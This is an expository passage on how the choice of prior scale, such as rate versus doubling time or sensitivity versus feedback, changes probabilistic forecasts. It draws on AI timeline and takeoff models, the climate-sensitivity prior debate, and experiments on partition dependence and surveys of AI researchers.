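Averages still depend on whether growth is described by its rate or its doubling time. The AI Futures Project used lognormal priors in one of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. One input was a future doubling time with a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months. The median corresponds to a doubling time of 3 months under either description. But the average doubling time is 8 months, while the average growth rate is 10.6 doublings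 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of only 1.1 months. With a distribution this wide, "average growth" could mean either very fast or fairly slow progress.

### Forecasts based on coding uplift

In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to base much of its forecasting on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until AI reaches the Automated Coder level, at which it can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

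Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, used central estimates of a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

The doubling time is hard to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Doubling times of 2, 3.5 and 5 months give waits of 8, 15 and 21 months.

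Suppose the doubling time is between 3 and 9 months and the other inputs stay at Kokotajlo's values. The chance of an Automated Coder within two years is then 44% with a flat prior over doubling time, 58% with a log-uniform prior and 70% with a flat prior over growth rate. The forecasts differ even though a doubling time of 3 to 9 months is the same range as 1.3 to 4 doublings a year.

The project's model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware research, so another of the project's forecasters added a maximum length for takeoff, the period between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each simulation draws this maximum from four values with equal probability: two years, five years, ten years and infinity (no maximum).

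No continuous flat prior over the length could include infinity. On the reciprocal scale, the four values become minimum speeds of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 takeoffs per year, so infinity becomes an ordinary end point. Changing the scale doesn't alter the probabilities of four separate values, but changing the list does. With these four values, the chance of a maximum of five years or less is 1/2. Adding 20 and 50 years to the list would lower it to 1/3. This is the partition problem again, since someone has to choose the list before running the model.

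### Automation speed and automation slowness

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, replaces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters with eight. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute E grows:

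f = 1/(1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln H)))

Here H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Multiplying effective compute E by e^(1/v) raises the automated share f from 50% to 73%, so 1/v measures how slowly automation responds to better AI. People do the remaining tasks and are the bottleneck, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 99% of the tasks makes research labour a hundred times as productive.

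Kwa gives every input a triangular prior, whose density rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly. For automation, he puts this prior on 1/v, between 1.5 and 4.2, and notes that v itself then doesn't have a triangular distribution. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 67-fold increase if it is 4.2.

We can see how much this choice matters by putting the same kind of prior on v. The table below is illustrative and assumes the peak is in the middle of each range. The last row keeps the prior on 1/v but uses the narrower range of 2.1 to 4.2 favoured by Kwa's colleague David Rein.

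| Triangular prior over | Median increase in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% | Chance that 1/v is above 3 | Chance that 1/v is above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness, 1/v | 17-fold | 40% | 10% |
| Speed, v | 9-fold | 10% | 2% |
| Slowness, with Rein's range | 23-fold | 63% | 16% |

Kwa found that slow automation alone delays 99% automation until 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. His overall median is late 2032.

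The difference in medians changes the timeline by about a year. Kwa estimates that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that constant rate, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 5.1 years with the median from the first row and 4.0 years with the median from the second. In Kwa's full model, the difference would depend on his other inputs, since automation also speeds up software progress.

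A reasonable argument for Kwa's scale is that 1/v is the logarithm of a factor by which AI has to improve, and people may find that factor easier to judge than the steepness of a curve. But this argument depends on what people can estimate, and equal ignorance about v and 1/v wouldn't favour either one.

### Returns to software research

Once AI systems do the research themselves, a takeoff model has to include the effect of AI progress on the speed of research. Better software lets a fixed amount of hardware do more research, which improves the software further. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so each new one takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

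The result depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. If S is efficiency and R is cumulative input, then S is proportional to R^r.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. To double S once more, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The additional research needed is therefore 2^(1/r) times as much as for the previous doubling, but AI now does research twice as fast. The next doubling takes

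2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling is faster than the one before. When r is below 1, the additional research grows faster than the capacity to do it and progress slows down.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |
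| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

The hardware is the same in all three rows. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Real software cannot improve without limit, so r must eventually fall.

Suppose we know only that r lies between 1/2 and 2. With a flat prior over r, the chance that r is above 1 is 1/1.5, or 2/3. With a log-uniform prior, it is 1/2. With a flat prior over 1/r, the number of doublings of research needed for one doubling of software, it is 1/3, because 1/r also lies between 1/2 and 2 and is below 1 when r is above 1.

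As with von Mises's wine and water, r and 1/r have the same range, and both are natural choices. An economist thinking about research productivity would use r, while one thinking about how hard ideas are to find would use 1/r. A third option is the ratio of successive doubling times, 2^(1/r − 1), which lies between 0.71 and 2. A flat prior over this ratio puts the chance of accelerating progress at only 23%.

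The data do not yet show whether r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the available measures of research inputs and outputs are poor.

Kwa's model uses an exponent β that works like 1/r. Each doubling of cumulative research output gives 1/β doublings of software efficiency. His prior for β is triangular between 0.3 and 1, so 1/β ranges from 1 to 3.3. If the prior peaks in the middle, the chance of more than two doublings is 16%. With a symmetric triangular prior over 1/β instead, the chance would be 63%. The two models' numbers aren't directly comparable, because research output in Kwa's model also depends on compute and rises less than proportionally with labour.

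### How Forethought's model samples its inputs

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also from Forethought, turns this reasoning into a simulation. It starts when AI can do the work of every researcher at an AI company, with the effect of replacing each person with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. The main simulation then holds computing hardware fixed and draws three important inputs at random:

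| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The medians for the speed-up and r are the geometric midpoints of their ranges, as in a log-uniform prior. The median for the distance to the limits is the arithmetic midpoint of its range, but this distance is measured in orders of magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. A flat prior over the distance is therefore log-uniform over the efficiency gain itself.

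In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero at the limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the limits, and progress then slows down. One-sixth of the median distance is less than two orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden measure AI progress by how many years it would take at the recent rate. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

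The log-uniform form protects r from disagreements about whether to use r or 1/r. As an illustration, we can keep the published ranges and change only the scale:

| Prior flat over | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that the initial speed-up is above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 81% | 87% |
| Its logarithm | 58% | 60% |
| Its reciprocal | 33% | 29% |

The reciprocal of the speed-up is the time a piece of progress takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take. The 6 in the second column comes from an analysis by Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the model. He pointed out that if r stays at exactly 1, three years of AI progress fit into one year only if software progress speeds up more than sixfold. The model attributes half of recent progress to software and half to hardware, so with hardware fixed, software has to supply both halves.

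We still have to choose end points for a log-uniform prior. If we double the upper limit on r to 7.2, the chance that r is above 1 rises from 58% to 68%. If we instead halve the lower limit to 0.2, the chance falls to 44%.

Modelers must also choose which inputs to draw independently. In this model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research. Let λ be the exponent for this effect, and let β describe how quickly ideas become harder to find, so that r = λ/β. Davidson and Houlden draw r and λ independently, so a high λ tends to come with a high β. They consider the objection that λ and β are more fundamental, but reply that the best evidence is about r, since one can compare the growth of research inputs with the growth of software efficiency.

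For example, suppose λ is 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability. If r is known to be 1.2, β must be 0.25 when λ is 0.3 and 0.5 when λ is 0.6. If we ignore this link and draw λ and β independently from those same values, r becomes 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The probability that r is above 1 falls from 1 to 3/4, although the possible values of λ and β haven't changed.

The meaning of r also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI in parallel would help. By this measure, they assume that software has recently doubled every three months, whereas the training compute needed for a given ability has halved every six. One estimate for computer vision gives 1.4 doublings of training efficiency per doubling of research. Converting this estimate from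 training efficiency to runtime efficiency could halve it to 0.7, although gains from other techniques and from better capabilities push it back up. The unit matters because the threshold is exactly 1 only if doubling software doubles the research labour available.

### The effects of range and model structure

Changing how a model works can move its forecast more than changing the scale of a prior. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project assumes that AI time horizons double faster as AI improves. When Kokotajlo replaced this with a constant doubling time and kept his other inputs the same, his model's date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030.

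In the earlier ten-doubling example, a steady change in doubling time can matter more than the choice of prior. If the first doubling takes six months and all the others take the same time, ten doublings take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 39 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 96. Switching from a uniform prior on doubling times to one on growth rates moved the average only from 80 months to 66.

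Kwa reports an even larger effect in the AI Futures Project's model, where the factor by which successive doublings speed up or slow down could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This was one of his reasons for leaving time horizons out of his own model. In that model, β and 1/v affect the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Raising β to 0.9 still gives a median in 2034, so he concludes that a date after 2036 would require both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation.

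The AI Futures Project also compared its December 2025 model with the one behind *AI 2027*. With median inputs, the newer model moved the predicted date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two years of this delay to a smaller effect from early research automation, and about one year each to updated input estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments in the model. The older model left out diminishing returns to software research, so it treated a lasting doubling of research speed as a lasting doubling of software growth.

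The project's takeoff model estimates the ratio of successive doubling times from other inputs, including how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments. If only this skill improved after full automation, each doubling in the median case would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings would get faster.

For Forethought's model, Finnveden and Davidson tested several changes to the structure and the limits. The following results are for the chance of more than ten years of progress within one year:

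| Version of the model | Chance |
|---|---|
| Published version | 17% |
| Allowing time to retrain AI systems | 19% |
| Starting with a gradual speed-up before full automation | 32% |
| Keeping r constant until software reaches its limits | 33% |
| Removing the limits | About 60% |

The gradual version also starts with a higher r and more distant limits, so its result reflects changes in range as well as structure. In a separate test, Davidson raised the upper estimate of how far software could improve beyond human-level learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This added about ten percentage points to the chance of ten years of progress within one year, but hardly changed the chance of three years of progress in the same time.

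Finnveden explained the 33% as roughly a 60% chance that r is above 1, times a 60% chance that the limits leave room for ten years of progress. With the same approximation and the published range for r, a flat prior over r would give about 0.81 × 0.6, or 49%, and a flat prior over 1/r would give about 0.33 × 0.6, or 20%. The choice between r and 1/r therefore changes the chance by about 29 percentage points, nearly twice the 16-point difference between the published version, where r declines gradually, and the version where r stays constant until software reaches its limits.

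## Climate sensitivity: the same dispute in a field with data

Climate scientists have argued since the mid-2000s over a choice much like the one between r and 1/r. They want to know how much the Earth will eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Unlike AI forecasters, they have more than a century of temperature records and evidence from past ice ages. Even so, changing the prior could more than triple the upper end of a published range for this warming.

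### Sensitivity and feedback

The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is the climate sensitivity, S. Doubling traps roughly 3.7 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat lost per square metre for each degree of warming, so

S = 3.7/λ

For example, S is 3 °C if λ is 1.23. Melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, which lowers λ and raises S. (Some papers give λ a negative sign and add a minus sign to the formula.)

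As with doubling times and growth rates, a prior that is flat over λ has a density over S proportional to 1/S². If we know only that S lies between 1 and 10 °C, the priors compare as follows:

| Prior flat over | Probability that S is above 4.5 °C | Probability that S is above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 61% | 44% |
| Logarithm of either | 35% | 22% |
| λ | 14% | 7% |

Measurements often do little to correct a high prior probability of extreme warming. λ differs by 1.85 between S = 1 °C and S = 2 °C, but by only 0.25 between S = 6 °C and S = 10 °C. A measurement of λ that easily distinguishes 1 °C from 2 °C may therefore be too imprecise to distinguish 6 °C from 10 °C. The likelihood is nearly flat at high values of S, so the posterior there keeps the shape of the prior.

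A 2006 study by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory shows how large the effect can be. They used satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation to estimate λ at 2.3 ± 1.4. A prior roughly flat over λ gives a 5–95% range for S of 1.0 to 4.1 °C, while a prior flat over S up to 18.5 °C gives 1.2 to 14.2 °C.

If we approximate the measurement error as normally distributed, the probability that S is above 6 °C is about 2% with the flat prior over λ and 29% with the flat prior over S. Lowering the upper limit on S from 18.5 to 10 °C reduces the 29% to 15%, although the limit is not based on the satellite data.

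### Choosing the prior by the forecast

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, argued that any probability for S depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on observations. To remove the arbitrariness, they proposed choosing the prior to suit the purpose of the forecast, with a prior flat over S for estimating S and one flat over the transient response for forecasting warming this century. The transient response is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1% a year.

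The transient response increases less than proportionally with S, because the oceans delay a larger share of the warming when S is high. A flat prior over the transient response therefore gives less weight to high values of S than a flat prior over S does.

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, in its 2007 assessment, mostly followed this proposal and used priors flat over the quantity being estimated. It noted that a flat prior over λ is not flat over S, and that flat priors over S generally favour high values more than expert judgement does. Its reason for using them was that a common prior makes it easier to compare what different data imply. The assessment also gave some results under other priors:

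| Study | Prior | 5–95% range for S |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and colleagues | Flat over S | 1.2–11.8 °C |
| Frame and colleagues | Flat over the transient response | 1.2–5.2 °C |
| Forster and Gregory | Roughly flat over λ | 1.0–4.1 °C |
| Forster and Gregory | Flat over S | 1.2–14.2 °C |
| Forest and colleagues | Flat over S | 2.1–8.9 °C |
| Forest and colleagues | Based on expert judgement | 1.9–4.7 °C |

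The lower ends hardly move, while the upper ends change by a factor of about two to three and a half. The IPCC pointed out that expert priors may count evidence twice, because the experts already know about the warming of the past century and their judgement is then combined with the same temperature records.

The assessment's main comparison chart showed Forster and Gregory's result only in a version converted to a flat prior over S. The independent researcher Nicholas Lewis objected, in *Nic Lewis on IPCC Climate Sensitivity* (2011), that the IPCC had given no justification from statistical theory for the conversion and had relied instead on Frame and colleagues. The IPCC's next assessment showed both the original and converted versions.

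### The case against wide flat priors

The climate scientist James Annan argued in *comment on frame et al* (2006) that using a prior flat over whichever quantity the question asks about leads to contradictions. Suppose a measurement of some positive quantity X gives 2, with a standard error of 0.5. If we ask about X, the prior is flat over X, and the probability that X is above 3 is 2.3%. If we ask about X⁴, the prior is flat over X⁴, and the probability that X⁴ is above 81 is 7.8%. But X⁴ is above 81 exactly when X is above 3, so the rule gives two probabilities for the same claim.

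The dispute over climate sensitivity is the cube factory problem with a measurement added. Bernardo's reference priors also depend on the quantity of interest, but that doesn't much help someone who has to decide how likely dangerous warming is.

Annan also objected to Frame and colleagues' aim of reporting what a study implies for someone with no prior knowledge of S. Annan thought that users want the best estimate from everything scientists know, and that this estimate should be less uncertain.

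Annan also complained that a wide flat prior expresses a strong belief in high sensitivity. According to *ipcc ar4 comments* (2007), two of his opponents, Myles Allen and David Frame, had called this complaint "just a rhetorical flourish". But the arithmetic supports him, since a prior flat from 0 to 20 °C gives a 70% probability to values above 6 °C before anyone looks at the data.

In a 2011 paper, Annan and his colleague Julia Hargreaves showed that results from flat priors depend strongly on the upper limit chosen for the prior. They then tried two other priors, one based on expert opinion and the other a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. With both, the 95% upper limit on S was close to 4 °C and well below 6 °C.

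The Cauchy prior is also open to question. Annan considered the 18% probability it gives to values above 6 °C rather high, and in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009) he called the prior "fairly pathological and hard to recommend". Its tail is so heavy that if economic damage rises steeply enough with warming, the expected damage is infinite whatever the observations show. But he argued that even this prior led to much less alarming estimates than many published ones.

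The climatologist Judith Curry disagreed, arguing in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) that scientists know too little about S to justify precise probabilities. She suggested methods that allow a range of probabilities instead. Annan and Hargreaves had accepted that no prior can represent complete ignorance. They had also anticipated her objection, arguing that economists and policy analysts were already using precise distributions for S, so it mattered whether those distributions were reasonable.

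### Lewis and the Jeffreys prior

Lewis tried to remove the investigator's choice of prior by computing it from the statistical model, as Jeffreys's rule does. In 2013 he applied this method to the analysis by Forest and colleagues, but he also used newer data, so the prior was not the only change. The Register's *More and more likely that double CO2 means &lt;2°C* (2013) presented the result as evidence of low sensitivity. Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate research, replied that Lewis's was a single study using one of many possible methods, and that the overall evidence still pointed to 2 to 4.5 °C.

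Lewis's reanalysis of Frame and colleagues isolates the effect of the prior better. In *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014) explains that their model had two unknowns: climate sensitivity (S) and the rate at which heat mixes into the deep ocean. The data were the warming attributed to greenhouse gases and the heat capacity of the climate system. Frame and colleagues mistakenly treated probability densities for these two quantities as likelihoods, so their results did not use the priors they had stated. Their later correction raised the upper limit under a flat prior over S to 14.5 °C.

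Lewis estimated climate sensitivity, S, in several ways from the same data. He first used the change-of-variables rule to convert the densities for the two observable quantities into a density for the two unknowns, S and ocean mixing. Applying the Jeffreys prior to the likelihoods gave an identical result, and a method that uses no prior gave almost the same range. A prior flat over both unknowns, however, raised the median by almost 50% and nearly tripled the 95% limit.

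The Jeffreys prior looks extreme. At a moderate rate of ocean mixing, its density at S = 5 °C is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expected most climate scientists to call such a prior ridiculous. He defended it by arguing that its shape reflects the experiment, not how plausible different values of S are.

The agreement between the methods shows that the calculation is consistent, but the calculation still needs a prior. A density for an observable quantity already combines a measurement with some prior, often one that is flat over that quantity. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) argue in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* that many published estimates contain hidden priors of this kind. These priors enter when researchers mistake the probability of a measurement given the true value for the probability of the true value given the measurement.

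Lewis can reasonably say that a flat prior is easier to defend for a measured temperature than for S. But his method shows only what one data set implies about S, while Annan wanted a prior that also includes what scientists know from other evidence. The two could therefore agree on all the mathematics and still report different ranges.

### Several lines of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), reduced the influence of the prior by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Annan and Hargreaves were among the paper's 25 authors. Its measure of sensitivity, S, is based on the climate's response over the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide, and approximates the eventual warming.

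For their main calculation, they put independent flat priors on six feedbacks, including those from clouds and from ice and snow. Because λ is the sum of the feedbacks, its prior is also flat. They then repeated the calculation with a prior flat over S up to 20 °C, and tested both priors without the evidence on individual feedbacks:

| Evidence | Prior flat over | Median | 66% range | 5–95% range |
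|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | λ | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| All | S | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without feedback physics | λ | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without feedback physics | S | 3.7 °C | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

With Forster and Gregory's satellite data alone, changing from a flat prior over λ to one over S raised the 95% limit by about 10 °C. Here the same change raises it by 1.7 °C without the evidence on feedbacks and by 1.0 °C with all the evidence. The change affects forecasts for this century even less. Under a high-emissions scenario, it raises the median warming by the last two decades of the century from 3.5 to 3.8 °C, relative to 1986–2005.

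The last ice age is the strongest evidence against high values of S. When the climate is close to equilibrium, its temperature change is proportional to S, so a high S implies a very cold ice age. If S were 6 °C, the ice-age world must have been about 7 °C colder than before industrialization, which is at the extreme end of the estimates. The ice sheets must also have cooled the planet less than half as much as most studies suggest. Evidence like this makes the likelihood fall at high S, where the satellite data had left it nearly flat.

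Sherwood and colleagues prefer the flat prior over λ because a flat prior over S implies that the feedbacks tend to offset each other. S is high only if the six feedbacks nearly cancel, so a prior that makes high values of S as likely as moderate ones must also make that cancellation likely. In their version of the flat prior over S, each feedback has a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. Learning about ice would then change one's beliefs about clouds, although nobody has observed a link between the two feedbacks. This is a better argument than an appeal to ignorance, but it relies on knowing that λ is a sum of separate physical processes. Sherwood and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that a flat prior over λ makes high values of S improbable from the outset.

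Combining evidence narrows the range correctly only if the errors are largely independent. The IPCC warned in 2007 that ignoring shared errors can lead to overconfidence. Sherwood and colleagues looked for such errors and worried that if climate models are wrong about where the oceans will warm most, the feedback evidence and the historical evidence could both be off in the same direction. Allowing for this widened the 5–95% range based on those two lines of evidence only modestly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. They also removed each line of evidence in turn, in case they had missed a larger dependence.

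### Disagreement after the 2020 assessment

Lewis published a response in 2022 that again computed the prior by a formal rule but also changed some of the inputs. Skeptical Science quotes his median of 2.16 °C and 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C, and attributes the difference from the 2020 assessment mostly to the changed inputs.

In 2024 Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest described Lewis's criticisms as differences of opinion about methods and priors that had little effect on the result. Lewis rejected this in *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), saying he had identified errors, some of which mattered a great deal. He thought the most fundamental error was an invalid likelihood, which no choice of prior would correct.

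Lewis's median is almost 1 °C lower than the median of the main 2020 calculation and is below that calculation's 5th percentile. Switching between the two flat priors moved the 2020 median by only 0.4 °C.

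## Experiments on how the scale offered shapes people's estimates

Expert judgement supplied some of the priors in the climate dispute, and it supplies many inputs to AI forecasts, such as likely doubling times. The questions experts answer usually come with a scale or a list of categories. Psychologists have found that the categories affect the answers, because people lean towards giving each category an equal share of the probability. They call this partition dependence.

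### Equal shares for the categories shown

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about the same event, Sunday being the hottest day of next week. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), so an equal share is 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so an equal share is 1/7.

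Their participants were students at American universities. In one experiment, 94 of them answered questions about the weather, a lacrosse league and share prices. The two-way wording produced more answers of 1/2 (19%, compared with 8% under the other wording) and fewer that gave each day, team or company an equal share (19%, compared with 49%).

The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Another 73 participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of a job offer. The median estimate was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with a wording that suggested a one-in-ten share.

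These experiments were small. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of them in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* with 603 American adults, each of whom saw only one kind of wording. The average answers to the two wordings differed by 0.08 to 0.48 standard deviations in the replication, compared with their estimate of about 0.5 to 0.9 in the original experiments.

We can also express the effect as the weight that people put on equal shares. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a combination of the support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. If this combination is a weighted average, the weight on equal shares is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the equal shares. For the Sunday question, this weight is (31.9 − 26.7)/(50 − 14.3), or about 15%.

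| Question in the replication | Equal share, two-way / other wording | Average answer, two-way / other wording | Weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 4% |
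| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 47% |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 31% |

These weights assume that the wording makes everyone think of the possibilities it suggests, but many people don't follow it. A third of those who saw the two-way Sunday question still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the seven days on their own. The weight could therefore be higher for people who did follow the wording.

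The effect for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance, and the two statistical tests gave conflicting results for the lacrosse question. The replication also found no effect on choices. Participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose most, and 21% took the bet with the two-way wording and 24% with the other wording. In the original experiment, the figures for a similar bet were 23% and 11%. The 2025 participants made only hypothetical choices, whereas some of the original participants received real rewards.

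Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The results support a real effect whose size varies widely from question to question.

### Experts and continuous quantities

Partition dependence matters more for forecasting if it also affects experts and quantities without natural categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied what happens when analysts divide the possibilities into ranges and ask someone for the probability of each. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. They found the bias with continuous variables as well as separate events. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected specialists in decision analysis.

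*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports a similar effect of experience. The way options were grouped influenced how people spread money among beneficiaries or choices across a menu, but less so among people with more relevant experience. Ding and Feldman also describe a study in which experienced recruiters chose candidates who varied more on whichever characteristic the experimenters had used to group them.

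Expertise therefore seems to help most when it gives people strong evidence about the quantity they are estimating. An AI researcher may know a lot about training methods but have little evidence about how much compute AGI needs.

Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't remove the bias. Judith Curry suggested such ranges for climate sensitivity, and in principle they let people express ignorance without choosing a partition. But in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave lower and upper probabilities that also depended on the partition.

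Subtracting answers may help more. *Interior Additivity* explores this kind of approach for continuous variables. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2035, 30% by 2045 and 50% by 2055. We ask about each date separately, and each answer gives 30% weight to 1/2 and 70% to their actual belief. They answer 22%, 36% and 50%. Subtracting gives each decade 14%, so the two decades are equally likely, as the person believes. This works because the weight on 1/2 contributes the same 15 percentage points to each answer, which cancel when we subtract. The period before 2035 still gets 22% instead of 10%, so subtracting corrects the relative sizes of the middle intervals but not the ends.

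### Miles per gallon

People can also misjudge a quantity by treating an inverse scale as linear. In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, management professors at Duke University, showed this with the fuel efficiency of cars. Americans usually measure it in miles per gallon, but the fuel a car needs for a given distance is proportional to the reciprocal, gallons per mile.

Duke Today's *Gallons Per Mile Makes More Sense* (2008) describes an example in which most people thought that going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon would save more fuel than going from 18 to 28. Over 10,000 miles, the first change saves 94 gallons and the second saves 198.

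Mongabay's *tool helps overcome miles per gallon illusion* (2008) reports that students in three experiments consistently undervalued small improvements to the least efficient cars. According to RealClimate (2008), people judged correctly much more often when Larrick and Soll gave them gallons per mile instead of miles per gallon. The US government later added fuel used per distance to its fuel economy labels, as Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* notes.

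People can make the same mistake with growth rates and doubling times, because a given increase in the growth rate saves much more time when growth is slow. A forecaster who assumes that equal increases in the growth rate save equal amounts of time will underestimate how much the date depends on the growth rate when growth is slow.

However, the car question has a correct answer, because the distance is fixed and the buyer wants to know how much fuel the car will use. Miles per gallon is more useful to someone with a nearly empty tank who wants to know how far the remaining fuel will go. The experiment shows that people calculate badly on an inverse scale, but not whether someone who knows nothing about a car should have a flat prior over miles per gallon or gallons per mile.

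### Asking AI researchers for a year or a probability

The largest surveys of AI researchers compare two scales. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. A random half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to become that likely. The other half received three future dates and estimated the probability that AI would reach each milestone by those dates.

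One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who gave years expected a 50% chance of it within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and reported a date of 2047, but their headline date would have been about 2040 if they had asked everyone for years and about 2057 if they had asked everyone for probabilities.

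Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the original answers, before any curve-fitting. The medians for high-level machine intelligence were as follows:

| Researchers who gave years | Researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance after 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance after 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance after 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

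The difference also appears for other milestones. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who gave probabilities predicted later dates than those who gave years. In 2023, half of those who gave probabilities thought there was at least a 90% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople within 50 years. More than 85% of those who gave years expected the chance to reach 90% in less than 50 years.

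Partition dependence doesn't explain this gap very well. The three dates divide the future into four periods, and giving each period an equal share would mean a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. If we draw straight lines between the medians in the left column of the table, we get 23%, 50% and 77%, so a pull towards equal shares would have left these beliefs almost unchanged. If the researchers treated each date as a separate yes-or-no question, a pull towards 1/2 would have raised the first figure above 23%, but the actual answer was only 10%.

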